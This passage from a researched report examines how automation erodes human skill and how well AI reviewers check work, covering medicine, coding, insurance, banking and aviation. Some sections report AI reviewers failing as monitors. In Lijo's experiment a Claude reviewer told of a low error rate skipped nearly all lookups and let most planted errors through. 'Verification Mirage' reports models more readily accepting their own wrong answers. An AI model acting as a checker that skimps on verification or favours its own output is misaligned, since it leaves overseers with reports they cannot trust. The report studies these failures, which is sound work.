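*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that introduced AI in late 2021 and then used it on some days but not others. It compared 795 examinations from the three months before AI with 648 from days without it in the three months after. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), a Norwegian trial, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations.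 Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, then without it again.

| Share of examinations that found a growth | Poland, experienced doctors | Norway, experienced doctors | Norway, less experienced doctors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 28.4% | 28.3% | 31.9% |
| With AI | 25.3% | 26.7% | 39.5% |
| Without AI, after using it | 22.4% | 27.2% | 36.3% |

The Polish study counted adenomas and the Norwegian trial counted polyps of at least 5 millimetres, so the columns are not directly comparable. In Poland, the doctors' unaided detection rate fell by 6 percentage points, with a margin of error from 1.6 to 10.5. In Norway, Pedersen and colleagues found no significant change from the first stage to the last in either group, after adjusting for differences between patients. The less experienced doctors found more while the AI was on but kept no measurable benefit after it was removed.

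There is good reason to doubt that AI caused the whole Polish decline. Poland suspended its bowel screening programme in January 2022, so the centres took more patients from their waiting lists. They carried out 74% more examinations in the second period, and doctors may have been more rushed. The patients also differed between the two periods, although the decline remained after the researchers adjusted for age and sex. Even with AI, the doctors found adenomas less often than they had before the centres introduced it, which suggests that something besides their skill had changed.

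Budzyń and colleagues interpret that last result differently. Trials of AI in colonoscopy usually compare examinations with and without it. If using AI makes doctors worse when they work without it, those trials would make AI look more helpful than it is.

The Norwegian trial is reassuring but small. Its result for experienced doctors is compatible with a fall from 28% to about 23%, so it only narrowly rules out a decline like the Polish one. The doctors also went through the stages in a fixed order, so other changes over time could have affected the result.

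The two studies may also have measured different things. The Polish doctors kept alternating between days with and without AI, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that the Polish doctors became less focused and less motivated when working without AI. If so, they may have lost a habit of attention more than an ability, and a habit might return more quickly. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medical reasoning, found direct evidence of lost skill only in the Polish study.

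Some of the best-known warnings about automation come from aviation. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues cite research identifying pilots' loss of skill as a key reason for some fatal crashes, in which crews could not respond properly when automatic systems failed. Studies of crashes alone cannot show how often pilots lose skills, because they leave out the crews who took over successfully.

Automation can also help pilots in an emergency. Bainbridge describes a 1981 study by Johannsen and Rouse in which pilots using an autopilot reported planning less deeply when conditions outside the aircraft were abnormal. They reported planning more when the aircraft had an emergency, probably because the autopilot freed them from handling the controls. These findings are about how pilots think with the autopilot on, and are little evidence of how well they fly manually after years of using it.

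### People who never learn the skill

Two of the accountants had joined their department around the time the depreciation program arrived. They knew the standard cases but had never learned the finer points. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* uses the term "deskilling" for losing an ability and "never-skilling" for failing to develop one because AI does the work that would have taught it. A third risk, "mis-skilling", is learning something wrong from a machine's mistakes. Practice may restore a lost skill, but staff who never had it must learn it from the beginning.

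Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, tested whether AI prevents learning. They recruited 52 programmers who had never used a particular Python library (a collection of ready-made code) and randomly gave half of them an AI assistant. Everyone had up to 35 minutes for two tasks with the library, then took a quiz without AI. The quiz tested whether they understood the concepts, could read the code and could find errors in it.

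The programmers with AI scored an average of 4.15 points lower out of a possible 27. Shen and Tamkin call this a 17% difference, although 4.15 out of 27 is about 15%. Chance alone would produce a gap this large in about one in a hundred experiments. The AI group was not significantly faster, but all 26 people in it finished both tasks, while four of the 26 people without AI ran out of time.

The gap was largest on questions about finding errors, the skill a reviewer most needs. The people without AI had made more mistakes during the tasks and had to fix them on their own, which probably taught them how the library fails.

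The researchers also watched recordings of the sessions and sorted people by how they used the assistant.

| How people used AI | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had AI write the code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |
| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |
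| Had AI write all the code | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Began by asking questions, then handed over the work | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Repeatedly asked AI to find or fix errors | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |

The 12 people in the top three groups averaged about 69%, and the 12 in the bottom three averaged about 33%. How people use AI may matter more than whether they use it. But the groups are tiny, and people chose their own approach, so the best learners may simply have asked better questions.

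The experiment lasted about an hour and tested people immediately afterwards, so it does not show what they would remember months later. The assistant was a chatbot built on GPT-4o, which is now an old model. Shen and Tamkin expect a larger loss with coding agents, because people can use them without thinking about what to ask.

Their early trials also showed that it can be hard to make people practise without AI. In the first trial, 35% of those who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway. In the second, which had stricter warnings, about 25% still did.

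In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people solved logic puzzles without AI, then with AI help available, then without it again. Those who asked for help did worse in the final stage, and people asked more often when help cost them less. People who find puzzles hard may also ask for more help, so it is harder to tell whether the help caused the worse results.

*When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a programming contest website, from 2018 to 2025. Some users' records fitted a pattern suggesting that AI was replacing their practice. Users who fitted this pattern more strongly tended to improve more slowly, except those linked to the teams for two elite competitions. The paper suggests that contests without AI select people who use AI to supplement their practice. But the study was observational, so the elite competitors may differ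 from other users in many other ways.

### Where future reviewers come from

Most automation starts with routine cases, which are the cases beginners learn on. A new claims clerk might spend months on broken windows and stolen bicycles before handling a disputed flood claim. If the system decides all the simple claims, the insurer has little reason to hire a beginner.

Suppose 15% of staff leave each year. When the insurer had 250 clerks, it had to train about 38 new ones a year, and it could choose its future experts from among them. With ten reviewers, it has one or two vacancies a year. Four or five of the original reviewers would remain after five years, and two after ten.

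The insurer could fill those vacancies with clerks trained elsewhere, as long as other insurers were still training them. Each company saves money by leaving the training to its competitors, but if they all do so, nobody trains new reviewers. The shortage might take a decade to become obvious, because the existing experts would still be working.

Current data are poorly suited to giving early warning that AI is eroding learning at work. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) points out that records of AI use at work capture people applying existing skills much more readily than they capture people learning new ones. Controlled experiments can measure learning, but only on a small scale. The paper does not claim that AI is already eroding learning across the workforce, only that current measurements could miss it.

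Less skilled reviewers could also affect the systems themselves. Mitchell and colleagues note that developers commonly train AI models on human feedback. If reviewers approve bad work because they cannot recognise it, later models could learn to produce more of it.

### Companies that cut jobs, then hired again

A company can lose its ability to step in much faster by dismissing the people who have it. Some employers have since reconsidered such dismissals, according to 24tv.ua's summary of a 2026 Associated Press report. One of them, the Swedish payments company Klarna, dismissed many customer service staff because it expected chatbots to do their work, but later had to start hiring again quickly. Its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg News that the company had gone too far in using algorithms to cut costs.

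In June 2026 Ford said that it had hired or promoted 350 experienced engineers after AI tools for quality control performed worse than it had expected. Ford still uses the tools but combines them with its engineers' expertise.

The recruitment company Robert Half heard similar accounts from hiring managers in finance, marketing, law and healthcare. They said that their companies were reopening positions they had closed mainly because of AI or automation. They gave three main reasons:

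- The systems needed more human supervision than the companies had expected.
- The technology could not reproduce the knowledge and experience that staff had built up.
- AI was of limited use in tasks that required professional judgement.

The first reason resembles Bainbridge's point that automation creates supervisory work. The second is about the unwritten knowledge clerks use when they doubt a claim from a particular street. An analyst at the research firm Forrester added that companies rarely count informal duties, such as supporting colleagues or resolving a crisis, when deciding which jobs to cut. Much everyday accounting and data-handling work is also poorly documented, which leads machines to make systematic errors.

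These cases have important limits as evidence. Robert Half is a staffing firm, so it benefits if employers believe they need more people. A report about companies that changed their minds also leaves out those that cut jobs and were satisfied. Still, the cases show that some employers misjudged what their staff did, and Siemiatkowski's admission is more direct than anything Amazon or Meta has said about the effect of its own cuts.

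Hiring people back may not restore what a company had. Former employees may no longer trust the employer, and those who return can ask for higher pay or guarantees about future cuts. The time away probably matters too, since people forget more of the job the longer they are gone.

Even perfectly preserved skills cannot make up for a shortage of staff. If the insurer's system stops for five days, its ten reviewers can decide 2,000 claims by hand, leaving 48,000 waiting. Keeping another 40 experienced clerks would reduce that backlog only to 40,000 and would cost £9,600 per eight-hour day at £30 an hour. The insurer therefore loses most of its ability to decide claims by hand as soon as the clerks leave. The remaining reviewers' skills are more useful for recognising faults and deciding which claims are urgent than for clearing the backlog.

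### When a skill can be let go

People have always abandoned skills that machines made unnecessary, often sensibly, because practising an obsolete skill takes time they could spend learning a useful one. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues give the examples of typing replacing cursive handwriting and automatic gearboxes replacing manual ones. Rinta-Kahila (2024) later reported that the accounting manager still thought the depreciation program was highly beneficial and blamed the trouble on complacency. That view is reasonable, since the firm had seven years of faster work before its difficult recovery. However, nobody calculated whether the savings exceeded the cost.

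Losing a skill is safe if nobody will need it again. Bainbridge argued that when stopping a process is simple and cheap, an automatic shutdown is enough. An aircraft in flight cannot stop, so someone has to be able to fly it. The insurer is between these two cases, because customers can wait a day for a payment but not a month. Some failures happen within seconds, too fast for any operator to help. Bainbridge wanted a reliable automatic response to these, and thought that nobody should build the system if such a response was impossible and the consequences of failure were unacceptable.

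Losing a skill can also be safe if someone else keeps it. The accounting firm recovered partly because its former supplier still understood depreciation, and because colleagues in other departments and outside trainers could help. But relying on a supplier gives the supplier more bargaining power, and all its customers may need help at once, as in a shared outage. If every accounting firm had used the same program and forgotten the rules, relearning them would have been much harder.

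Some parts of a job matter less than others. Shen and Tamkin tested the skills needed to supervise AI and left code writing out of their quiz because people can easily look up the exact wording of a command. The insurer's reviewers could forget which screen to use for registering a claim without much harm, but they could not check a refusal without knowing what the policy covers, even if the system never stopped working.

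It is hard to be sure that nobody will need a skill again. The firm's accountants needed their old knowledge because managers withdrew the depreciation program to tidy up the firm's IT, not because the program failed. The managers did not realise how much the accountants depended on the program. Having the accountants prepare a few reports by hand each year would probably have revealed the problem beforehand.

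## Can AI systems do the checking instead?

The insurer's ten reviewers read 16% of its claims and may recognise fewer than half of the errors in those claims. An AI reviewer could read all 10,000 claims without getting tired, and the insurer could run more copies if the volume grew. It would also be cheap. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) paid about $0.30 to have a leading model review a research paper, or about four cents for each error it found.

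Reading everything makes rare errors much easier to notice. If five payments a day go to the wrong account and an AI reviewer recognises 40% of such errors, it has a 92% chance of catching at least one each day, compared with 27% for the ten reviewers. But this assumes that missing one error makes it no more likely to miss the next. An AI reviewer that cannot recognise this kind of error at all will miss all five every day.

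### When a second checker helps

Two checkers that each miss 30% of errors let 9% through if their misses are independent, but 30% if they miss exactly the same ones.

*Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (Han, 2026) extends this to longer chains, in which an output goes ahead only if every checker accepts it. The table uses Han's formula with a correlation of 0.3 between any two checkers' misses.

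| Checkers | Errors that get past all of them, if misses are independent | If misses have a correlation of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% |
| 2 | 9% | 15% |
| 3 | 2.7% | 9.5% |
| 5 | 0.24% | 4.9% |
| 10 | 0.0006% | 1.8% |

With 100 errors a day, ten independent checkers would let one through every six or seven years, while ten correlated checkers would let through almost two a day. The gap grows as checkers are added because the errors that survive the first few checks are the ones this kind of checker finds hardest. If 5% of errors fool every copy of a model, at least 5% will escape however many copies are added. Han tested the theory only on simulated data, but it gives a good reason to add a different kind of check rather than another copy.

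Having a model check its own work is probably the worst choice. *Verification Mirage* (2026) had six models judge wrong answers to medical questions about images, without telling them which model had written each answer. Models were more likely to accept a wrong answer if it was their own. A model from another company is a better choice, but it is not fully independent, because different companies' models often make the same mistakes.

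### What AI reviewers catch

Researchers can test an AI reviewer by planting errors in research papers and counting how many it finds. Litvak planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. *To Err Is Human* (Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues, 2025) planted 90 in copies of five AI papers, and *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues, 2026) planted 357 in 30 papers. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (Nguyen, Hao and colleagues, 2026) covered eight fields, from genomics to econometrics.

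| Test | Weakest system caught | Strongest system caught |
|---|---|---|
| Bianchi and colleagues, AI papers | (one system tested) | 60% |
| Litvak, psychology | 30% | 71% |
| Nguyen and colleagues, eight fields | 12% | 72% |
| Zubeldia and colleagues, astrophysics | 1% | 71% |
| Zubeldia and colleagues, machine learning | 2% | 81% |

The best systems did better than the people in the 2026 experiments, who caught about 40% of planted errors, but the tasks were too different to compare directly. Models released since these tests would probably score higher.

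Nguyen and colleagues' results show that AI reviewers tend to miss the same errors. Their two best models missed 28% and 32% of the errors, so if the misses had been independent, only 9% would have got past both. Under the same assumption, less than 1% would have got past all six models, but 16.7% did. Some of those may not have been real errors, because the researchers inspected 40 planted errors by hand and judged only 33 to be clearly valid.

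In Litvak's test, the systems together caught 93 of the 100 errors, and running the same model three times found nothing new. The seven they missed were all omissions. For example, Litvak deleted one paper's statement that it had reported all its measures, and none of the systems flagged that there might be others. An insurer's AI reviewer might likewise miss that a refusal letter no longer mentions the right to appeal, since every sentence in the letter could be correct.

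Using a different model for the second review may help. In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in code, tutorials and presentation scripts that a Claude model had written. Two reviews by the same Claude model found 42.7% of the errors, while one review by it and one by another company's model found 56.7%. But the mixed pair was not significantly better than two reviews by the strongest outside model, so the gain may have come from the outside model's skill at reviewing rather than from combining models. Song also had no raw output from the Claude reviews, which makes the comparison hard to check.

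A checker that flags everything would catch every error, so false alarms matter too. Bianchi and colleagues checked 316 mistakes that their system had reported in published papers and confirmed 263 (83%). Zubeldia and colleagues found that, for most systems, fewer than 10% of the flags on papers without planted errors were clearly false, although AI models did most of the judging. Nguyen and colleagues put one system online, where users liked 407 of its comments and disliked 283. False alarms were the most common reason for a dislike.

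Instructions can matter as much as the model. Claude Code caught 29% of the errors in Zubeldia and colleagues' astrophysics papers when given a one-sentence request for a review, and 61% when given detailed instructions, partly because it started writing programs to check the numbers. Even then, it never opened the cited papers, although it could have. A system that always had to retrieve the cited papers caught 47% of the citation errors, and no other system caught more than 27%. An organisation therefore cannot assume that its own reviewer will match a published catch rate, even if it uses the same model.

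### An AI reviewer that stopped looking

Lijo, who modelled how long people should spend checking, also ran an experiment on AI reviewers. One Claude model drafted briefs containing nine financial figures from three companies' quarterly reports. Another Claude model reviewed each draft and could look up the true figures one at a time. Its instructions counted each lookup as 3 minutes lost and each missed error as 10 hours lost.

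Lijo planted a wrong figure in 12 of 40 drafts, an error rate of 30%. When the reviewer was given the true rate, it let no wrong figures through. When Lijo told it the rate was 3%, nine of the 12 wrong figures got through, so 22.5% of the briefs went out with an error.

The reviewer had followed its instructions sensibly. Looking up all nine figures took 27 minutes, while at a 3% error rate, leaving a draft unchecked would lose an average of 18. It therefore looked up nothing in 29 of the 40 reviews. Across the whole experiment, it corrected every error that its lookups exposed, and the errors it missed were all in figures it had not looked up.

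A warning did not fix this. Lijo told the reviewer to treat claims about the drafter's record as unverified. In 26 of 40 reviews, the reviewer labeled the 3% figure unverified and then checked nothing. It missed seven of the 12 errors.

This differs from the prevalence effect in people, who can look straight at a rare target and miss it. The likely remedy also differs, because software can force the reviewer to look up every figure, regardless of its estimate of the error rate. Lijo's experiment covered one reviewer model and one task, so other models may behave differently. Even so, if a fault at the insurer raises the error rate from 1% to 30% and the AI reviewer's instructions still describe the system as 99% accurate, the reviewer may check very little just when errors have become common.

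AI review can also waste money. Lijo had a stronger model review 20 unaltered drafts from a small model and compared this with having the stronger model write the briefs alone. The review corrected nothing, and the two-model process cost 2.2 times as much and took 3.2 times as long.

### Checks that do not need judgement

Some checks don't depend on a person or an AI recognising a mistake. At the end of each day, the insurer's software can compare the total of its approved payments with the money that left its bank account, and the number of claims received with the number decided. A double payment will show up as a difference even if the paperwork looks convincing. A mismatch like this exposed Citigroup's $81 trillion entry after two people had missed it.

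| Check | What it can catch at the insurer | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Reconciling totals | The system pays a claim twice | The system refuses a valid claim |
| Automated tests | The system gets a sample claim wrong | A kind of claim that nobody put in the tests |
| Mathematical proof | Any case in which the software could break a stated rule | A mistake in the rule |

Simple software can also find some of the omissions that AI reviewers miss. Searching every refusal letter for the paragraph on appeals would take almost no time.

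Such checks can run while a model is still working. *Catch It Where It Happens* (2026) checked individual steps in models' mathematical reasoning, taking about 22–25 milliseconds per check, and sent any errors back to the model to correct. It compares these checks to checksums, the extra digits computers use to detect garbled messages. Just as a correct checksum does not show that a message is true, checking each step cannot establish that the model is solving the right problem or started from true premises.

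Proof goes further than testing because it covers every case at once. Engineers write down a property the software must always have, and a program uses logic to show that it holds or to find a case where it fails. This is most useful when there are too many cases to test. In *Project C2*, Amazon engineer Brooker (2026) gives the example of three machines using a method called Paxos to agree on a value. The steps of a single round can happen in more than 90,000 different orders, even before counting lost or repeated messages.

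AWS's Project C2 combines language models with this kind of automated reasoning. Brooker reports that it found more than 800 bugs in 22 open-source projects, including race conditions like the one behind the AWS outage of October 2025. The bugs tended to be in failure-handling code, which seldom runs but is essential when something goes wrong. This is the company's own account of a product it is opening to selected customers, so the claim that the best AI models miss these bugs needs independent testing.

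AWS used proofs before it used AI agents. AWS says that a formal description of S3, its storage service, helped it find a bug and prove that no others of the same type remained. In All Things Distributed's *A chat with Byron Cook on automated reasoning and trust in AI* (2026), Cook says that AWS now runs its existing proof tools on changes that AI agents make to its code. A fluent explanation from the agent cannot change the result of such a check.

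*Verified but Vacuous* (2026) points out that proof-checking software can accept an AI-written program even when the proof is not tied to any meaningful requirement. In the simplest case, the program states no result that it has to achieve, so there is nothing for it to get wrong. Someone therefore has to check that the requirement is the right one. The insurer could prove that its software never pays more than the limit on file, but the proof would still hold if an employee had entered that limit as £500 instead of £5,000. The insurer also cannot use such a proof to show that a burst pipe caused a stain on a ceiling.

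### AI flags, and people decide

People and AI reviewers tend to notice different things. Nguyen and colleagues compared AI and human expert reviews of 70 papers. On average, about seven paragraphs per paper received comments from both, nine only from people and 15 only from AI systems. Human reviewers wrote most of the comments about a paper's overall contribution, and AI systems wrote most of those about particular claims, experiments and equations. This is a reason to combine them, for example by having AI point to possible errors and people decide what to do.

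Chohlas-Wood simulated this arrangement for SNAP, the US food-benefit programme, using real errors that auditors had found in 2024. The simulation assumed that AI would flag 80% of the errors visible in a case file and that one flag in five would be false. AI could not flag errors that were not visible in the file, such as income the applicant never reported.

| | A person checks an AI flag | A person searches without a flag |
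|---|---|---|
| Time | 5 minutes per flag | 10 minutes per part of the case |
| Chance of correcting an error | 80% | 50% |

In the simulation, 27 jurisdictions (26 states and Washington, DC) started at or above 6%, the payment error rate at which states will have to share the cost of benefits. This is how many of them each method could bring below that level:

| Method | Jurisdictions below 6% |
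|---|---|
| People check only the AI flags | 19 |
| People search the cases that a statistical model rates as riskiest | 25 |
| People check the AI flags, then search cases without flags | 26 |

Flags alone fell short of the target because the AI flags 80% of visible errors and people correct 80% of those, which leaves at least 36% of visible errors and all the invisible ones. Adding ordinary searches caught some of the remaining errors. Searching alone typically cost about seven times as much as the combination to reach the target.

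The cost advantage depends on the assumption that people who search without a flag correct only half the errors. If they corrected 80%, both methods that include searching would reach the target in all 27 jurisdictions, and searching alone would cost 2.8 times as much as the combination. Flags alone reached the target in 14 to 27 jurisdictions, depending on which errors AI can detect. Nobody has yet shown that AI can flag SNAP errors this reliably.

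The simulation also had AI checking work done by people. If an AI system made the decisions and a similar model checked them, the two might share blind spots, and the checker could flag far fewer than 80% of the errors.

Errors are much rarer at the insurer than in the benchmarks, so a larger share of the flags would be false. Suppose an AI reviewer flags 70% of the wrong claims and 3% of the correct ones. Each day it would flag 70 wrong claims and 297 correct ones. At 12 minutes a flag, the ten human reviewers would need 73 of their 80 working hours to check them all. If they corrected 80% of the real errors, they would fix 56 a day, compared with about six now. In the remaining time they could read about 130 other claims at three minutes each, which would be their only chance to find errors the AI reviewer missed.

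## Do automated workflows lose more overall?

Automation could reduce an organisation's average losses and still make its worst losses bigger or more frequent. The invented insurer's system fails completely on one day in 200. Over time it makes about as many errors as the clerks did, but half of them happen on that day. The best real evidence on averages and extremes comes from US banks, where losses rose with AI investment, and from Swedish breast screening and airlines, which both became safer.

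### Banks that invested more in AI lost more

McLemore and Mihov studied 259,408 loss events from 2010 to 2018, using the confidential loss reports that large US banks send to the Federal Reserve. The 36 banking groups in the study held about 82% of the industry's assets.

To measure AI investment, McLemore and Mihov counted the staff whose online CVs mentioned AI in a job title, job description, patent or publication. The average bank had 65 such staff per 100,000 US employees. An increase of one standard deviation, about 100 more per 100,000, was associated with 24% higher quarterly losses relative to the bank's assets. For the median bank, with $174 billion in assets, that is about $12 million a quarter.

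One AI specialist per thousand staff is unlikely to cause so much damage, so the staff count is probably a proxy for the bank's wider use of AI. It also misses AI that a bank rents from a supplier. *Does AI Cause Higher Operational Losses at Banks?* (Mihov and McLemore, 2025), a short summary of the research, reports that 10% more AI investment raises losses by 4%. The main estimate in the full paper implies an increase of about 1.5% for a bank with an average share of AI staff.

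Banks with heavy losses might have bought AI to reduce them, which would produce the same pattern. To test this, McLemore and Mihov used banks' past hiring. Banks tend to keep recruiting from the same universities, and some of these were strong in AI research before companies wanted AI specialists. When demand rose after 2010, banks that already recruited there could hire AI staff more easily. The researchers scored each bank by the share of its technical staff in 2010 who came from such universities, and looked only at the part of AI investment that this score predicts.

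Losses still rose with AI investment, and the estimated effect was twice as large. The simpler estimate may have been too low because counting CVs is a crude measure. Or the score may reflect something else, such as more complicated business at banks that recruit from leading research universities. The effect remained when McLemore and Mihov adjusted for universities' strength in computer science, local job markets and each bank's losses from 2000 to 2009. When they compared each bank only with itself over time, the increase was about 16%.

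The rise may also be temporary. Losses went up about a year after a bank increased its AI investment, and the researchers found no clear effect before or after that. They suggest that banks need time to connect new tools to old systems and to train staff. But the estimates for the other years are imprecise, so they could have missed a smaller lasting effect.

According to Mihov's *Selected Publications*, the *Review of Corporate Finance Studies* has accepted the paper. Nobody appears to have published a reply or repeated the test on later data. The data end in 2018, before banks had AI agents that could send payments or change records by themselves.

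### Which losses grew

McLemore and Mihov ran the same test on each of the Basel Committee's seven loss types. Dividing each type's result by the total gives its share of the increase.

| Loss type | Share of the increase | Probability of a result this strong by chance |
|---|---|---|
| Clients, products and business practices | 35% | 5% |
| External fraud | 25% | 0.5% |
| Execution, delivery and process management | 22% | 18% |
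| Internal fraud | 18% | 31% |
| Business disruption and system failures | 1% | 9% |
| Physical damage and employment practices | slightly below zero | 16% or more |

The paper names client problems, external fraud and system failures as the drivers because those results are the least likely to be due to chance. System failures contributed little in dollars, though, and most of the clear increase came from lawsuits, fines and external fraud. AI could plausibly contribute to these, for instance if a lending model treats some groups of customers unfairly or a new online service gives criminals another way to commit fraud. The loss reports do not record whether AI was involved in an event.

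The execution category, which includes processing errors, is the closest to clerical mistakes. If AI had eliminated many of these mistakes, losses in that category should have fallen. The estimate is an increase, but it is too uncertain to distinguish from no change. The study could easily have missed a fall, however, because it excluded every loss below $20,000 to make the banks comparable.

Some banks report that AI has reduced their fraud losses. Bank of America's technology chief, Hari Gopalkrishnan, said the bank's losses fell after it upgraded its AI models, according to National Mortgage News' *Bank of America, JPMorganChase execs report returns on AI*. This is the bank's own account, and it does not contradict the study, because better detection can stop more of the fraud a bank already faces while its new digital services attract other kinds.

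### The largest losses grew most

McLemore and Mihov also counted how often banks had losses that were unusually large relative to their assets. Their coefficients give these increases when AI investment is one standard deviation higher.

| Size of loss event | Average number per bank per quarter | Increase |
|---|---|---|
| All events of $20,000 or more | 252 | 17% |
| Largest 10% | 23 | 22% |
| Largest 5% | 12 | 27% |
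| Largest 1% | 2.6 | 30% |

The increase grows steadily with the size of the event, as the theory of rare large losses would predict if AI makes errors more likely to share a cause. The pattern could also have other explanations, such as AI-heavy banks facing bigger lawsuits.

At these banks, the largest 1% of loss events made up about 82% of losses relative to assets and about 84% of the increase associated with AI. The average loss was $181 million per bank per quarter, but the median was $21 million. A bank that judged its automation by a typical quarter would therefore miss most of its eventual losses.

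Large losses can also hurt other institutions. *Operational Risk is More Systemic than You Think* (Berger, Curti and colleagues, 2020) found that operational losses at large US banks from 2002 to 2016 increased the risk to the financial system as a whole.

The pattern may not be specific to AI. Frame, McLemore and Mihov (2024), in *Financial Innovation and Risk*, found that banks with more financial patents also had higher losses and more extreme events. In their AI study, McLemore and Mihov adjust for patents, so the AI result does not simply repeat the earlier one. But both results would make sense if banks tend to lose money when they adopt complicated things quickly.

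### Evidence that AI makes businesses steadier

Other research finds that AI reduces some risks. *Artificial Intelligence Makes Firm Operating Performance Less Volatile* (Babina, Fedyk and colleagues, 2025) found that firms investing more in AI had steadier sales, earnings and cash flows. McLemore and Mihov also cite studies in which AI helped firms recover faster from natural disasters and helped commercial banks reduce the share of loans that borrowers stopped repaying.

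These findings are compatible. A bank that uses AI to forecast demand and choose borrowers could steady its ordinary business and still suffer a few more large fraud or legal losses. Bad loans also count as credit risk, not operational risk, and McLemore and Mihov warn against applying their result to other kinds of risk.

### Breast screening with less reading

The strongest evidence that automation can reduce both work and mistakes comes from MASAI, a trial in Sweden's breast screening programme. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to ordinary screening, in which two radiologists read every scan, or to screening with AI support. The AI scored each scan from 1 to 10 for cancer risk and marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. One radiologist read scans that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10, according to AusDoc's *AI mammography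 cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*.

The trial's main measure was interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between a clear screening result and the next scheduled screening. They are the closest thing in screening to escaped errors, although some of these tumours may have been absent or too small to see at the time of the scan. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports the final results.

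| | With AI support | Two radiologists, no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Radiologists had 44% less reading to do, and screening found 29% more cancers, according to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*.

The evidence is weak for AusDoc's headline that AI cut interval cancers by 12%. There were roughly 82 with AI and 93 without it, a difference that could easily be chance. The data are compatible with anything from 35% fewer to 18% more. Before the trial, the researchers had decided to accept AI support if they could rule out an increase of 20% or more, and it narrowly met that standard. The improvement in the share of cancers found at screening is clearer, though some of the extra cancers found might never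 have harmed the patient.

MASAI measured averages, and a trial of this size could reveal little about a fault that appears once in several years. Its design limits the harm from such a fault, because one radiologist would still read each woman's scan even if the software wrongly gave every scan a low score. At the insurer, by contrast, reviewers never open 84% of claims.

The trial also measured how much reading radiologists did, but it did not test the effect of employing fewer of them. In the announcement of the full results, quoted by AJMC, lead author Jessie Gommers said the results could justify using AI to ease radiologists' workload so that they could do other clinical work. A hospital that cut posts instead would have fewer people to take over if the software stopped.

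### Aviation's safety record

Flying has become much safer during decades of growing automation. Worldwide, a passenger's chance of dying fell from 1 in 350,000 boardings in 1968–1977 to 1 in 13.7 million in 2018–2022, according to MIT News' *Study*. Fatal crashes, which are extreme events, have also become rarer. IATA (2026), the airlines' trade association, reports one fatal accident for every 5.6 million flights in 2021–2025, compared with one for every 3.5 million in 2012–2016.

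Newer and more automated jets crash less often. Airbus' *A Statistical Analysis of Commercial Aviation Accidents 1958* (2026) sorts jets into four generations. In the newest, computers pass the pilot's commands to the control surfaces and block any commands that would take the aircraft outside safe limits. Over the past ten years, these jets had 0.04 fatal accidents per million flights, compared with 0.14 for the previous generation. Fatal accidents in which the crew lost control were 91% less frequent.

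Airbus has an interest in this comparison, since its aircraft made 79% of the newest generation's flights in 2025. Airbus leaves out the Boeing 787 that crashed in June 2025, killing 260 people, because investigators have not yet classified the cause. Including it would raise the newest generation's rate to roughly 0.05. Airbus also puts Boeing's 737 MAX in the older generation. Two of those aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019 after an automatic system repeatedly pushed their noses down, the kind of shared software fault that automation can add. Moving them to the newer group would narrow the gap but probably not close it.

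Automation was also not the only change. Arnold Barnett, who co-wrote the study MIT News describes, credits new technology, extensive training and the work of regulators. Countries in the least safe group had 36.5 times as many deaths per boarding as those in the safest group. This gap is far wider than the one between generations of aircraft, so an airline's training and oversight may matter more than its cockpit computers.

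A single year can differ a lot from the trend. IATA counted 51 accidents in 2025, three fewer than in 2024, but deaths on board rose from 244 to 394. Two crashes accounted for more than 77% of the 2025 deaths.

### What screening and aviation kept

Companies that automate office work often drop safeguards that the Swedish trial and the airlines retained. The invented insurer is a fairly extreme example.

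| | Breast screening trial | Airlines | Invented insurer |
|---|---|---|---|
| People on each case | At least one radiologist | Pilots on every flight | Reviewers read 16% of claims |
| Speed of change | Randomised trial over 20 months | Newest generation made 59% of flights 37 years after its introduction | All claims at once |
| How missed errors come to light | Researchers track later cancers | Investigations and confidential reports | Samples and complaints |

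Airlines adopted computer-controlled jets slowly because aircraft last for decades and are expensive to replace, not as a safety measure. The delay still gave manufacturers and regulators years of experience with a small fleet before most passengers depended on the technology. By contrast, a company can give an AI agent all its claims within a week.

Airlines also still employ pilots who can take over, even if they lose some manual skill. Airbus expects the industry to need 633,000 new pilots over the next 20 years. Some banks may be less prepared. An opinion article in American Banker argues that banks have cut back older manual processes as they reorganised work around AI, and that their written plans may not work with today's staff.

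Investigating harmless or nearly harmless events, as aviation does, can expose a common-cause failure early. On October 30, 2025, a JetBlue A320 flying from Cancun to Newark suddenly lost altitude, injuring several people, according to OPB's *Airbus calls for ‘immediate’ software upgrade to A320 aircraft* (2025). Airbus (2025) found that intense solar radiation could corrupt data that the flight controls need, and on November 28 it asked airlines to act immediately. The fix could affect much of a fleet of about 6,000 jets, Kammel and Philip (2025) reported. By December 1, fewer than 100 aircraft still needed it, according to American Machinist's *Airbus Recalls 6,000 A320 Jets* (2025).

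One flight in which nobody died therefore revealed a weakness in thousands of aircraft. Radiation did not disturb them all at once, so engineers had time to learn from the first incident. If an insurer sets a wrong payment limit, the fault affects every relevant claim from the start, so the insurer gets no early warning from a single case.

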